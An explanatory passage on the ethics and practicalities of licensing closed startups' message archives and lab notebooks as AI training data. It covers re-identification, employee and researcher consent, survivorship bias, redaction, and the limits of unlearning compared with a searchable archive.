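SimpleClosure removes personally identifiable information before it licenses an archive. This may not be enough, because in a company of ten people, a message about the payroll system can identify its author without a name. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects: "It's not generic data. It's identifiable people." A company's founders decide to sell its archive, and the report doesn't mention consent from the employees who wrote the messages. Harm to those employees is expected, but nobody has measured it yet.

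These archives also cover only companies that closed, so a model that learned from them alone would greatly underestimate how often business plans succeed. This is the opposite of the bias in journals, which overrepresent successes.

Lab notebooks raise the same questions about price, ownership and consent. ResearchTrails covers 599 projects, and buying that many lab archives at the startups' prices would cost between $6 million and $60 million. A university or company often owns the notebook, so it might sell it without asking the researcher who kept it. The pages may contain patients' details, unpublished inventions and blunt remarks about colleagues. Removing these carelessly could also remove the doubt that made the notebook worth buying. If an entry says that a named technician suspects contamination, a developer should replace the name with a role and keep the suspicion.

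Researchers who know that a model will be trained on their notebooks may also write less frankly. A lab could reduce this risk by asking for consent at the start of a project and holding the records back until the results are published. It should tell researchers that their notebooks will be hard to withdraw after training, since current unlearning methods can leave the content in the model or damage its other abilities. If the lab instead kept the notebooks in an archive that the model could search, and didn't train on them, it could delete an entry when its author asks.
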